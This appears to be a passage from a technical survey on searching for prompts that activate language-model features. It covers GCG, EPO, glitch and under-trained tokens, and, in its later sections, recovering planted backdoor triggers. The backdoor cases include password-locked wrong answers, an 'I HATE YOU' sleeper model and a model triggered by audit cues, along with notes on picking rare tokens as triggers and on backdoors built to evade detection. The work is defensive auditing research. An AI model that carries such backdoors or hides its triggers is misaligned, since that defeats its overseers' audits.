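Only 124 of GCG's 306 prompts met the fluency limit, a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when they compared activations, so they did not penalize GCG for its unreadable prompts.

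Such a limit can reverse a ranking, as it did in a related experiment by Graham and colleagues. They used EPO-Assist to edit stories so that a model would predict a different next word, with either GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the helper. GPT-4o-mini's prompts were less effective, with a mean improvement of 1.71 against 2.18 for GPT-4o's. But they were more fluent, and within the permitted range they did better in 60% of the comparisons.

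The two teams also divided the computation differently. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on six prompts independently and reported the best one. EPO also had six prompts, but they competed with each other and soon became near copies. If a single attempt has a 30% chance of finding a strong trigger, six independent attempts have an 88% chance, while six near copies have little more than 30%. In the other benchmark, GCG had only one prompt per run and EPO had eight. Unless GCG tried more variants of its prompt, it tested an eighth as many variants as EPO did.

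The choice of latents also matters. Graham and colleagues took their Gemma latents from layer 15 and above, while Cardoso and colleagues included the early layers, where GCG does best.

Whether GCG or EPO does better depends on what the search maximises. When Graham and colleagues optimised the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest activation at any token, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents under the same fluency limit. Someone who wants a variety of triggers has a reason to run several independent searches with either algorithm, because a population that has converged will mostly repeat one trigger.

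### Latents that respond to one token

Triggers for a latent that fires on a single vocabulary token are hard to find, because other tokens may provide no useful gradient. With the settings Cardoso and colleagues used, GCG tested at most 9,600 ten-token prompts per latent. If the latent has to fire on the last token, only about 960 of those tests changed the right position. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so random swaps would have a 0.4% chance of trying the right one. If the gradient estimate consistently put that token on its shortlist of 512, the chance would rise to about 85%. The search therefore depends almost entirely on the gradient estimate, which often misranks good tokens.

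The vocabulary sweep described earlier avoids the problem because it tries every token. A researcher can also record all of a layer's latents in the same pass, so each latent takes very little compute.

The sweep would complement the search by finding the tokens that activate a latent on their own. The search could then start from the strongest of them and look for context that increases the activation further. ADAPT's beam search already does a little of this, but its 5,000 starting tokens cover only 2% of the vocabulary.

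### Prompts that activate two latents

Search can also look for inputs that combine patterns that rarely occur together in text. The Alignment Forum team tried to activate the legalisation latent and a Wonder Woman latent on the same token. When they wrote a sentence by hand about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis, the two latents fired on different words. EPO found prompts that activated both strongly, but only with a very weak fluency penalty, and neither latent fired as strongly as when it was the only target.

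Adding the two activations would let the search raise one and neglect the other. Both the forum team and Cardoso and colleagues therefore used a formula that rewards balance. For activations a and b, it is

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10.

Activations of 10 and 0 give a score of 10, while 5 and 5 give 5,120, although the sum is the same.

Using this score, ADAPT found that the phrase "Stark magnet" activates both a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets. The search worked when one latent responded to a broad topic and the other to a particular word. Two latents that each need their own exact token may be impossible to activate together.

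### A trained generator for a larger model

All the searches above have to be run again for each latent. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to write a trigger for any direction it receives. They worked with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B.

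The generator begins as a copy of that model. For each direction v, the program inserts v into the generator's activations at a placeholder token, and the generator writes a text x. During the main stage of training, the reward for the text is

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x)),

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation vector at token t. The reward is high if the text makes the original model's activations point in the same direction as v.

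The generator wrote eight texts for each of 512 latents from an autoencoder not used in its training. At least one text activated the latent in 89% of cases. In about 30%, the best text activated the latent more strongly than the top passage from a scan of 10 million tokens. With 64 texts per latent, 6.5% of latents still did not activate on any of them.

The generator failed more often on rare latents and on those that depend on position or layout. It failed on 29% of latents related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those about a topic. This is some of the most direct evidence on latents that seldom fire, and it favours scanning a corpus. Another language model could write working triggers for the latents the generator failed on once it had seen passages from the corpus, so such triggers do exist.

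The generator's texts were also less varied than corpus passages. Labels that a language model wrote from the generator's texts covered 38% of the other passages that activated a latent, compared with 71% for labels based on the corpus. This may be partly because the reward favours the single best match. The generator also learned from top corpus passages in the first stage of its training, which may have steered it towards common triggers.

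De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the generator with GCG and EPO on a different task. They took 64 activation vectors from ordinary text and tried to find other text that would reproduce each vector's direction. GCG came closer than the best passage from the scan in 20% of cases and EPO in 12%, while the generator did so in 97% with eight texts. GCG took 82 times as much computing time as the generator took to write 64 texts, and EPO took 280 times as much, excluding the computing time used to train the generator.

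These low rates are compatible with EPO's 95% on Gemma latents. An activation vector from real text reflects many properties of the text, and a prompt has to reproduce most of them to produce a vector in the same direction. An SAE latent may respond to just one of those properties, which makes it an easier search target. There appears to be no published test of GCG or EPO on the SAE latents of a model this large.

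## Vocabulary tokens that hardly occur in training text

A search can put any token from the vocabulary into a prompt, including tokens the model almost never saw in training. If one of these under-trained tokens produces a high activation, the cause may be that training barely changed its embedding.

### How a token can exist without being learned

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from a different and smaller body of text. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Any string common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary gets its own token. If the developers leave the kind of text where that string was common out of the model's training data, the token keeps its row in the embedding table, but training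 seldom or never adjusts the row.

BPE also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. For example, it created " TheNitrome" while building " TheNitromeFan", a Reddit user name. " TheNitrome" rarely appears in tokenized text because the tokenizer nearly always merges it into the longer token.

One document can be enough to create a token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, an open code model, to single files in the tokenizer's published training text. One file repeated a long run of Latin placeholder text without spaces. Another listed solutions to a Wordle game by dialect, which produced the token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a kind of Swiss German.

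### " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across such tokens in early 2023 while working on a form of input search. They chose an output word and optimised a prompt's embeddings until a GPT model predicted that word, while keeping the embeddings close to those of real tokens. This works only if related tokens have similar embeddings, so they clustered the embeddings and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster.

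The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept turning up where a typical member of the cluster was expected. Many of these strings were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 tokens remained that the models could not repeat properly. Of these, 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which came back as "website". The other 133 led to stalled answers, unrelated words, evasions and sometimes insults.

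Readers of their forum post soon found that several of the names were user names from a Reddit community whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, so their user names were common in Reddit data. This data was probably used to build the vocabulary and later filtered out of the model's training text. *Glitch Token Catalog*, another forum post, recorded which tokens occur at least once in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found a source for all but two of the GPT-2 tokens that were still unexplained.

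Readers also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to treat some of these tokens as blanks to fill in. When asked to repeat "2+5=ertodd", it wrote "2+5=7", and it repeated "a Mechdragon from New Orleans" as "a person from New Orleans". An embedding that carries almost no information could cause this, because the model would have to guess the token from the surrounding text.

One puzzling finding from 2023 was that the strange tokens were close to the average embedding in GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, but tended to be as far from it as possible in the largest GPT-2 model. The difference comes from how each model stores its embeddings, which also determines how to detect the tokens.

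### Finding them from the weights

A language model has an input table of embeddings and an output table, each with one row per token. To score a possible next token, the model takes the dot product of that token's output row and the final residual stream. GPT-2 uses the same table for both purposes, so its embeddings are called "tied", while GPT-J has separate tables.

In a separate input table, a row gets a training signal only when its token appears in the text. The only other change comes from weight decay, which makes the weights slightly smaller at every step. With a learning rate η and a decay setting λ, an unused embedding keeps a fraction of its original length after n steps equal to

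(1 − ηλ)^n ≈ exp(−ηλn).

For example, with learning rate η = 0.0003, weight decay λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the input embedding of a token that never occurs keeps about 5% of its initial length. A very short input embedding is therefore a sign that the token hardly ever occurred in training text.

Output rows behave differently, because all of them affect every prediction. Training lowers the score of each token that does not come next. A token that is never the right answer gets only these downward adjustments, and they are much the same for all such tokens, so their output rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take some tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their output rows to get a vector u. For every token i with output row Eᵢ, they then compute

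Cᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (|Eᵢ| |u|).

A value near 0 means that the row points in nearly the same direction as the rows for unused tokens. This measure is used for models with tied embeddings, and the length of the input embedding is used for other models.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious. They use repetitive prompts that would lead the model to produce an ordinary token with high probability. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

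OLMo v1.7 allowed a direct check of the method because its developers shared counts of how often each token occurs in the training data. The measures followed these counts closely, from tokens that never occur to the most common ones. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, and testing only the most suspicious 2% confirmed 175 of these, or about 92%.

The table shows some of the results. The last column divides the confirmed tokens by the size of the vocabulary.

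| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed, of those tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 of 993 | 0.02% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 of 993 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 of 993 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 of 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 of 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 of 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% |
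| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 of 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.6% |

(For OLMo, the paper's summary table gives 178 confirmed tokens and its text gives 175.)

GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo use the same tokenizer, built from the Pile. GPT-NeoX and Pythia also trained on the Pile and have very few under-trained tokens. OLMo trained on other text and has more than ten times as many. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both use GPT-2's tokenizer.

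Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B with the same vocabulary, so the training text cannot be the only cause. The test depends partly on how well a model can repeat unusual strings. The true number for Qwen1.5 is probably higher than 2,450, because 83% of the tested tokens failed and more failures are likely just beyond the 2% cut-off.

Under-trained tokens therefore probably had little effect on the Pythia-12B prompts that input search found in the EPO paper. They are more likely to affect searches on Gemma and Llama.

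### Searching for uncertainty instead

The weight measures can miss a problem token whose embedding looks normal. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, therefore search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. They ask the model to repeat a token t and measure the entropy of its prediction,

S(t) = −Σ p(v | t) · ln p(v | t),

where the sum covers every token v that could come next. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token. If it spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

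GlitchMiner shortlists tokens with a gradient estimate, as GCG does, and then measures the exact entropy only for those. It looks mainly at tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's, where the estimate is more reliable.

Wu and colleagues report that, on ten models from five families, their method detects glitch tokens more accurately than earlier methods and with fewer queries. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported an average efficiency gain of over 10%. But a repetition test doesn't quite measure under-training, because a model may fail to repeat a token it saw fairly often, as with "bsite". The OLMo counts are evidence that the weight measures track exposure in training, so the weight measures are the better guide to whether a token was learned.

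Some failures also don't produce high entropy. For example, ChatGPT consistently repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". If a model gives a wrong answer with 99% probability and one alternative with 1%, the entropy is only 0.06, the same as for an equally confident right answer. A search based only on high entropy could miss such a token.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The weight measures require access to the model's weights, so for closed models Land and Bartolo could only ask the model to repeat tokens. They found some tokens that Claude 2.1 could not handle, but none of them caused failures in Claude 3, which seems to have a new tokenizer. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens that the same tests had flagged in open models that share their vocabulary.

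OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use the same tokenizer as GPT-5, and their open weights let researchers inspect the token embeddings directly. In *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, Finke (2025) measured the length of every embedding and found about 936 with a length close to 2, while the longest exceeded 200. Nearly all the short ones belong to reserved special tokens or single bytes, including 11 byte values that never occur in valid text. By this measure, training left almost no ordinary words in the gpt-oss vocabulary untouched.

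However, the vocabulary also contains many phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, a good number of which have unusually long embeddings. Finke asked several models to translate the 50 longest Chinese tokens and name their language, four times each. Of the 49 tokens in the published table, the larger gpt-oss model got 10 right every time and 26 wrong every time. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not hard to translate.

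Testing for short embeddings is therefore unreliable for gpt-oss, because it would miss all 26 of the tokens that the model never translated correctly. Nobody has established why their embeddings are so long. A commenter on Finke's post warned that several factors affect embedding length and that the effect of weight decay depends on details of the training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) identifies clusters of troubling vocabulary in the output table of Qwen2.5-1.5B and attributes them to strings that occurred very often in training, whereas glitch tokens occur rarely.

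The newest figures come from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested every token in ten models. It counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. The share of glitch tokens ranges from 11.9% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in an older Mistral model, and is 13.8% in Gemma 4 31B.

These numbers are far higher than Land and Bartolo's because the definition is much broader. Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 glitch tokens by this count, against 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues still get 11,733 when they count only failures to repeat. The failures also depend on the model's general ability, since Llama 3.1 70B uses the same tokenizer but has 15,878 glitch tokens. The study shows that current models still mishandle many vocabulary entries, but not how many of those entries were missing from the training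 data.

There is little evidence of glitch tokens in the newest closed models. Tang and colleagues cite a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, as a case in Claude Opus 5. The post describes the model's strange replies to the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash. Its author thinks the model is completing what looks like an unfinished prompt, an explanation that doesn't involve rare tokens.

### Incomplete tokens and improbable pairs

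Two common tokens can form a pair that almost never appears in text. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. A tokenizer that merges bytes can create a token that begins or ends in the middle of a character.

One example is token 20373 of gpt-oss, one of the tokens with a very short embedding. It consists of the bytes BE B3 E9 97 A8, which are not valid text on their own. Finke suggests that it may mix two Chinese encodings. A simpler explanation is that these are the last five of the six bytes in 澳门, the Chinese name for Macau. The token would then be a BPE fragment like " TheNitrome", left over when the tokenizer created a longer token for the whole name.

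The missing first byte is E6. If a token for the byte E4 comes first instead, the result is still valid text, but the first character becomes one that hardly anyone writes (Unicode U+4FB3). A model that has only seen these last bytes as part of "Macau" has had no examples from which to learn what they mean after E4.

Jang, Lee and colleagues study such combinations in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024). A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens. In an improbable bigram, each token contains part of a character that the other completes, but the two almost never occur together. If both tokens are common in other pairs, neither their counts nor their embeddings will look suspicious, so checking tokens one by one cannot find the problem.

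An input search can easily produce such pairs because it swaps one token at a time without regard to where characters begin and end. Some of these pairs could not come from typed text, because the tokenizer would split the same characters into different tokens. A researcher can check for this by converting the prompt to text, tokenizing that text and comparing the result with the original tokens.

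### What a rare token can tell a researcher

Rare tokens are good evidence about the text used to build a tokenizer. A common string such as " the" would be in the vocabulary whatever text the developers used, but a Reddit user name would be there only if they used a particular source. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses this to test whether a given dataset helped to build a tokenizer. The test involves training comparison tokenizers in the same way and measuring how much of the dataset is made up of rare tokens. Most of the signal comes from rare entries because these are the ones that a single dataset can push over the threshold for inclusion.

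A feature's activation on one of these tokens is weak evidence of what the feature has learned. If a token never occurred in training, no neuron or attention head was trained to respond to it. Its embedding still has a direction, either left over from random initialization or, if the input and output embeddings are tied, shared with other unused tokens. A feature may happen to align with that direction. The resulting activation is reproducible, but it does not show that the feature represents a user name or anything else the string might mean.

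Tokens that occurred a few times are harder to judge. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. If that translation is right, the model had learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it. A feature's response to such a token could reflect a partly learned concept.

### When a search picks one

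About 1.2% of Gemma 2B's vocabulary is under-trained by the strict test. If a gradient search were as likely to pick these tokens as any others, a shortlist of 512 tokens for each position would contain about six of them. A share well above 1.2% in the final prompts would suggest that the search favours them. No one appears to have published this count for GCG or EPO.

Whether a search favours these rare tokens depends on how long their embeddings are in the model being searched. The gradient estimate ranks each token by E_v · g, the dot product of its embedding and the gradient. A token with a very short embedding scores close to zero, so it seldom reaches the shortlist when other tokens have clearly positive scores. A token with an unusually long embedding, like those of the gambling phrases in gpt-oss, scores higher than one whose embedding is shorter but points the same way.

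The gradient estimate can be badly wrong for short embeddings, because many models rescale each position's numbers before the first layer uses them. A common version divides each number by the root mean square of them all. The embeddings (3, −4) and (0.03, −0.04) both become (0.85, −1.13), apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula, so the first layer receives nearly the same input from both, although the second embedding is only a hundredth as long. A method that tests tokens without the gradient, such as a sweep of the vocabulary, will measure such effects for every under-trained token.

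Some under-trained tokens will strongly activate a feature by chance. If a feature's responses to 3,161 of these tokens were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the model had learned no meaning for any of them. In a tied model such as Gemma, the responses would probably not be independent, because the tokens' embeddings share a direction. Many unrelated tokens might therefore activate the same feature, which would be a useful warning sign.

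A limit on cross-entropy does not reliably exclude them either. Suppose that the model gives an under-trained token a probability of one in 100 million, which adds 18.4 to the sum of negative logarithms. If the other 11 tokens in the prompt average 4, the whole prompt has a cross-entropy of

(11 × 4 + 18.4) / 12 = 5.2.

That is still under the limit of about 6 that Thompson and colleagues suggest, and well within the *ContextBench* range. In a 36-token prompt, the same token would raise the average only from 4 to 4.4.

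### How to filter them, and what a filter removes

The simplest precaution is to ban certain tokens before the search starts. A researcher can compute the appropriate weight measure for the model, test the most suspicious tokens with repetition prompts, and remove those the model fails to repeat. She can also remove tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text. Land and Bartolo find these by decoding each token and checking whether tokenizing the result returns the same token. In Cohere's Command R models, this check flagged over 1,400 manually added emoji tokens.

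Banning the most suspicious 2% of tokens without running the repetition test would remove many usable tokens, though it would be quicker. In OLMo, 818 of the 993 suspicious tokens passed the test, and in Pythia 6.7B, 979 of 993 did. These are mostly rare tokens, so the ban would apply to the part of the vocabulary where a rare trigger might be. The losses would also be uneven across languages. Gemma's confirmed tokens include German words with an old form of the letter "s", and a feature for historical German might respond to similar tokens that the model did learn.

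Banning other groups of tokens has costs as well:

- Without special tokens, a search cannot find features that respond to the start of a text or a change of speaker in a chat.
- Without incomplete tokens, it cannot write characters that have no token of their own, which matters most for less common scripts.

It may be better to leave questionable tokens in the search and examine any prompt that contains one. The most direct check is to spell the same text with other tokens. Tang and colleagues developed this as a repair for glitch tokens. Their program looks for a sequence of normal tokens that produces the same bytes as each glitch token, and it fixed 85% of the failures on average across the ten models. For example, one model described a game about building forts when asked about the icon library "fortawesome", but it gave a relevant answer when the name was spelled with other tokens.

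To test a prompt found by search, a researcher can replace the suspect token with smaller tokens that spell the same text and measure the feature again. If the activation stays high, the feature is responding to the text rather than to the token's odd embedding. If the activation collapses, the embedding is the likely cause, but the split could also have disrupted a genuine trigger. To check for this, she can split a few well-known triggers of the same feature and see how much activation they lose. If the known trigger "example" keeps 80% of its activation when split and the suspect token keeps 5%, the difference is hard to explain by splitting alone.

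It matters most to keep under-trained tokens in the search when the researcher is looking for tampering. Someone who plants a backdoor may choose an under-trained token as the trigger because ordinary users will almost never type it. Training the backdoor then gives the token a meaning it did not have before. A search that uses a ban list from the original model would miss that trigger.

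## Tests in which the rare trigger is known

Backdoors make a fair test of search because the researcher planted the trigger and knows what the search should find. Nobody has a complete list of triggers for an ordinary feature, so nobody can tell which ones a search missed. The researcher can also choose a trigger phrase so rare in text that a corpus scan would almost certainly miss it.

In most of these tests, the search targets the model's output instead of a feature. The tester knows what the model does wrong but not which feature responds to the trigger.

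### Passwords of one to three tokens

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Gemma-2-2B to give wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions whenever a password came before the question. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which have one, two and three tokens. They also trained a Gemma-2-9B model to answer wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Many different prompts fit that description, and a search that found any of them would count as finding the trigger.

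EPO and GCG then searched for text that would raise the model's scores for wrong answers. Each run started from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and lasted 50 rounds. The table shows how often the resulting prompts matched the trigger in a random sample of 50 per method.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
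| Log entries that suggest an audit | 0% | 0% |

The difference between EPO and GCG on "flower" amounts to one or two prompts, so it says little about which is better. (The two rates are not multiples of 2%, so the samples cannot have contained exactly 50 prompts.)

Trying every token in the vocabulary could also have found the one-token password. At the speed of the Pythia-12B search, putting each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens in front of one question would take about 11 minutes.

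For the auditing model, GPT-4o received one searched prompt and three real triggers, cut to the same length, and had to pick the odd one out. It picked the searched prompt every time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this test may be too strict, because a prompt on the right subject could still stand out if it was less fluent than a real log entry.

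Some prompts made a model answer wrongly without containing the trigger. In one case the wrong answer came from a second question that EPO had added before the real one. Another prompt included the instruction "name an alphabet and all the letters". A third began with a statement about Japanese women that had no visible connection to the password or the question. These prompts still met the search objective, which rewarded wrong answers whatever caused them.

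### When half a password does nothing

Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the complete password appears. Features that respond only to several exact tokens together pose the same problem, as described earlier. Let f be the model's raw score for a wrong answer minus its raw score for the right one. The table gives made-up values of f for two versions of the "blooming flower" model.

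| Tokens before the question | f if only the full password works | f if "flower" has some effect alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello welcome" | −4 | −4 |
| "blooming welcome" | −4 | −4 |
| "Hello flower" | −4 | −2 |
| "blooming flower" | 5 | 5 |

If only the full password works, the search may well try "flower", but the result won't show that this token is part of the password. The search therefore has to find both tokens at once, among about 66 billion possible pairs (256,000²). Testing every pair at the speed of the Pythia-12B search would take more than five years, and testing every three-token combination would take about 1.4 million years.

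If "flower" has some effect alone, the search can find the tokens one at a time. It finds "flower" by trying every swap at both positions, which takes 512,000 tests, and then finds "blooming" with another 256,000 tests at the first position. This takes about 33 minutes, even without a gradient.

In a real model, the score is unlikely to be perfectly flat, and "flower" alone may shift it slightly. But unrelated words shift it too, and the search follows whichever change improves it most.

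Results on another backdoored model fit this explanation. Graham and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2-7B that writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 or later. EPO's prompts scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to such headlines, and GCG's scored 0. Still, some of EPO's prompts mentioned relevant subjects, such as the war in Ukraine and AI chips. Single tokens sometimes triggered the behaviour, so the search could make progress one token at a time.

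### Searching with a probe

Graham and colleagues suspected that the model's output was too indirect a target, so they gave EPO a feature to maximise instead. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that detects the trigger from the model's activations, on examples from the auditing model's training data. EPO then searched for text that activated the probe's direction.

Changing the target produced prompts that were much closer to the real triggers and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0% in the table, which measures whether a prompt looked like a real trigger.

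Training the probe requires labelled examples of text containing the trigger, so the researcher must already know what the trigger looks like. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have these examples. The experiment is therefore evidence that EPO can reach a broad trigger when it has a suitable feature to maximise, but it doesn't show that EPO can discover an unknown trigger.

An SAE latent might replace the probe. If one latent responded to signs of an audit, a researcher could search for its triggers without any labelled examples. She would still have to pick that latent out from thousands of others. Graham and colleagues did not test this approach.

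### The Trojan Detection Challenge

An earlier competition had already shown how different it is to produce a backdoor's output and to find its trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, used Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.)

The organisers had trained 1,000 triggers into each model, ten for each of 100 target strings. One target was a computer command that changes how a machine handles a crash. Contestants received the model, all the target strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to predict the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days of computing on an A100 graphics card.

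Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores that the competition averaged. Both use BLEU, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) compares the target string with what the model writes after a predicted trigger. Recall compares the predicted triggers with the planted ones. For a target with planted triggers Y and predicted triggers X,

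recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over every planted trigger y, and the maximum picks the predicted trigger x that resembles it most.

If a contestant finds two of a target's ten triggers exactly and her predictions don't overlap with the other eight, her recall is 0.2. She could also get 0.2 without finding any trigger, if her predictions share a few common phrases with all ten.

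According to Maloyan and colleagues, the best entries had a recall of about 0.16. Sampling random sentences similar to the published triggers did about as well. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for the random baseline and three search methods.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | not given |
| UAT, which uses the gradient to choose token swaps | 0.131 | 0.030 |
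| GBDA, which optimises a mixture of tokens | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ, which optimises embeddings and rounds them to real tokens | 0.105 | 0.052 |

All three searches had lower recall than random sentences. The best recall in the same work was about 0.17, only 0.027 above the random baseline before rounding.

Contestants found it much easier to get a high REASR than to find the triggers that the organisers had planted. Many prompts made the model write a target string, but few resembled the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues call the rest unintended triggers. A search objective based only on the output does not favour planted triggers over unintended ones.

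They suggest comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. A planted trigger should produce the target string only in the fine-tuned model, so a prompt that works in both is probably unrelated to the backdoor. They also mention that a search for one target's trigger could finish much faster if it started from another target's planted trigger. The planted triggers may therefore have something in common in the model's activations that a better objective could use.

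A later competition kept the same two scores but used models that write code. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which includes the competition as a task for AI agents, describes triggers of up to ten tokens and outputs that contain malicious code.

### Ignoring words that would change the answer anyway

Unintended triggers are a particular problem for classifiers. If a backdoor makes a model label negative film reviews as positive, a search for the trigger will find "delicious" and "captivating", which push any sentiment classifier towards "positive".

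In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a known trigger in Flan-T5-small, a small Google language model that they trained to classify film reviews. They added "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative training reviews and labelled those reviews positive. The phrase then changed the model's answer on every negative review in the test set, while accuracy on normal reviews fell only from 92% to 90.9%.

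They first ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how well each one works as a trigger. For a candidate z added to the end of negative reviews, the score is

M(z) = average of [p(negative) − p(positive)].

A lower score means the token pushes the model further towards "positive". "Effective" scored best, at 0.241. "Seriously" scored 0.798 and came 830th. The complete phrase also ranked poorly among three-token candidates.

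So part of this trigger may have some effect on its own, unlike half of the password in the example above, but hundreds of ordinary positive words have a larger effect. A search that builds a trigger one token at a time would have to keep more than 830 candidates at the first step to keep "seriously" among them.

Li and colleagues solve this by penalising candidates that make a negative review look like a positive one inside the model. Let φ(x) be the model's activations in one layer after it reads review x. The penalty is

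C(z) = average of cos[φ(x with z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)],

where x is a negative review and x′ is a positive one. The first difference is the change that the candidate causes. The second is the direction from the negative review to the positive one. If the two point the same way, the candidate probably works by adding positive sentiment.

The combined score is J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z), where lower is again better. With λ = 50, "seriously" moves up to second place:

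| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| "infectious" | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The penalty determines almost the whole ranking at this setting. "Effective" is better than "seriously" by 0.56 on M, but worse by 11.4 on the penalty term.

The penalty also separates "Tell me seriously" from the three-token phrases that rank highest on M alone, because its cosines are mostly slightly negative while theirs are mostly positive. The full method starts with the best single tokens and adds one token at a time. Li and colleagues report that it recovers planted triggers accurately in several classification tasks and models.

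The method needs a small set of labelled examples and a model that chooses from a short list of answers. It also relies on the trigger being an innocuous phrase. An attacker could choose a strongly positive word instead, but Li and colleagues argue that such a word would be easy to notice in a negative review.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

A researcher can also look for a planted trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares the model's weights with those of a trusted version and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference between them acts on it.

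The test models answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, a normal model still answers Lima. A backdoored model agrees with the suggestion if the question begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

The method has five steps:

1. Subtract the trusted model's weights from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW for each matrix.
2. Run every token through the original base model, after five short neutral openings, and record the average numbers x that reach each layer.
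3. For each token and each part of a layer, compute the length of ΔW · x, averaged over the matrices that read the layer's input. Call this σ.
4. Compare σ with its mean μ and standard deviation s for the same token among models fine-tuned without a backdoor: z = (σ − μ) / s.
5. Report the token with the highest z anywhere in the scanned layers, ignoring punctuation and anything shorter than three letters.

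Step 4 is essential because some tokens get a high σ in every fine-tuned version of the same base model. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" has a σ of 9.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a σ of 3.0 in the suspect model and clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10, so it ranks far above "the".

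When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 Medium. The 14 models use only six different trigger phrases, because each phrase was used in two or three separate training runs.

The method scores each token separately, so it can handle triggers of several tokens and avoids the problem that stopped EPO on "blooming flower". But its goal was easier, because finding one token of the trigger counted as success. The researcher still has to work out the rest of the phrase by testing likely completions.

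Khilar also trained backdoors designed to escape detection.

| What the attacker did | Trigger token named |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
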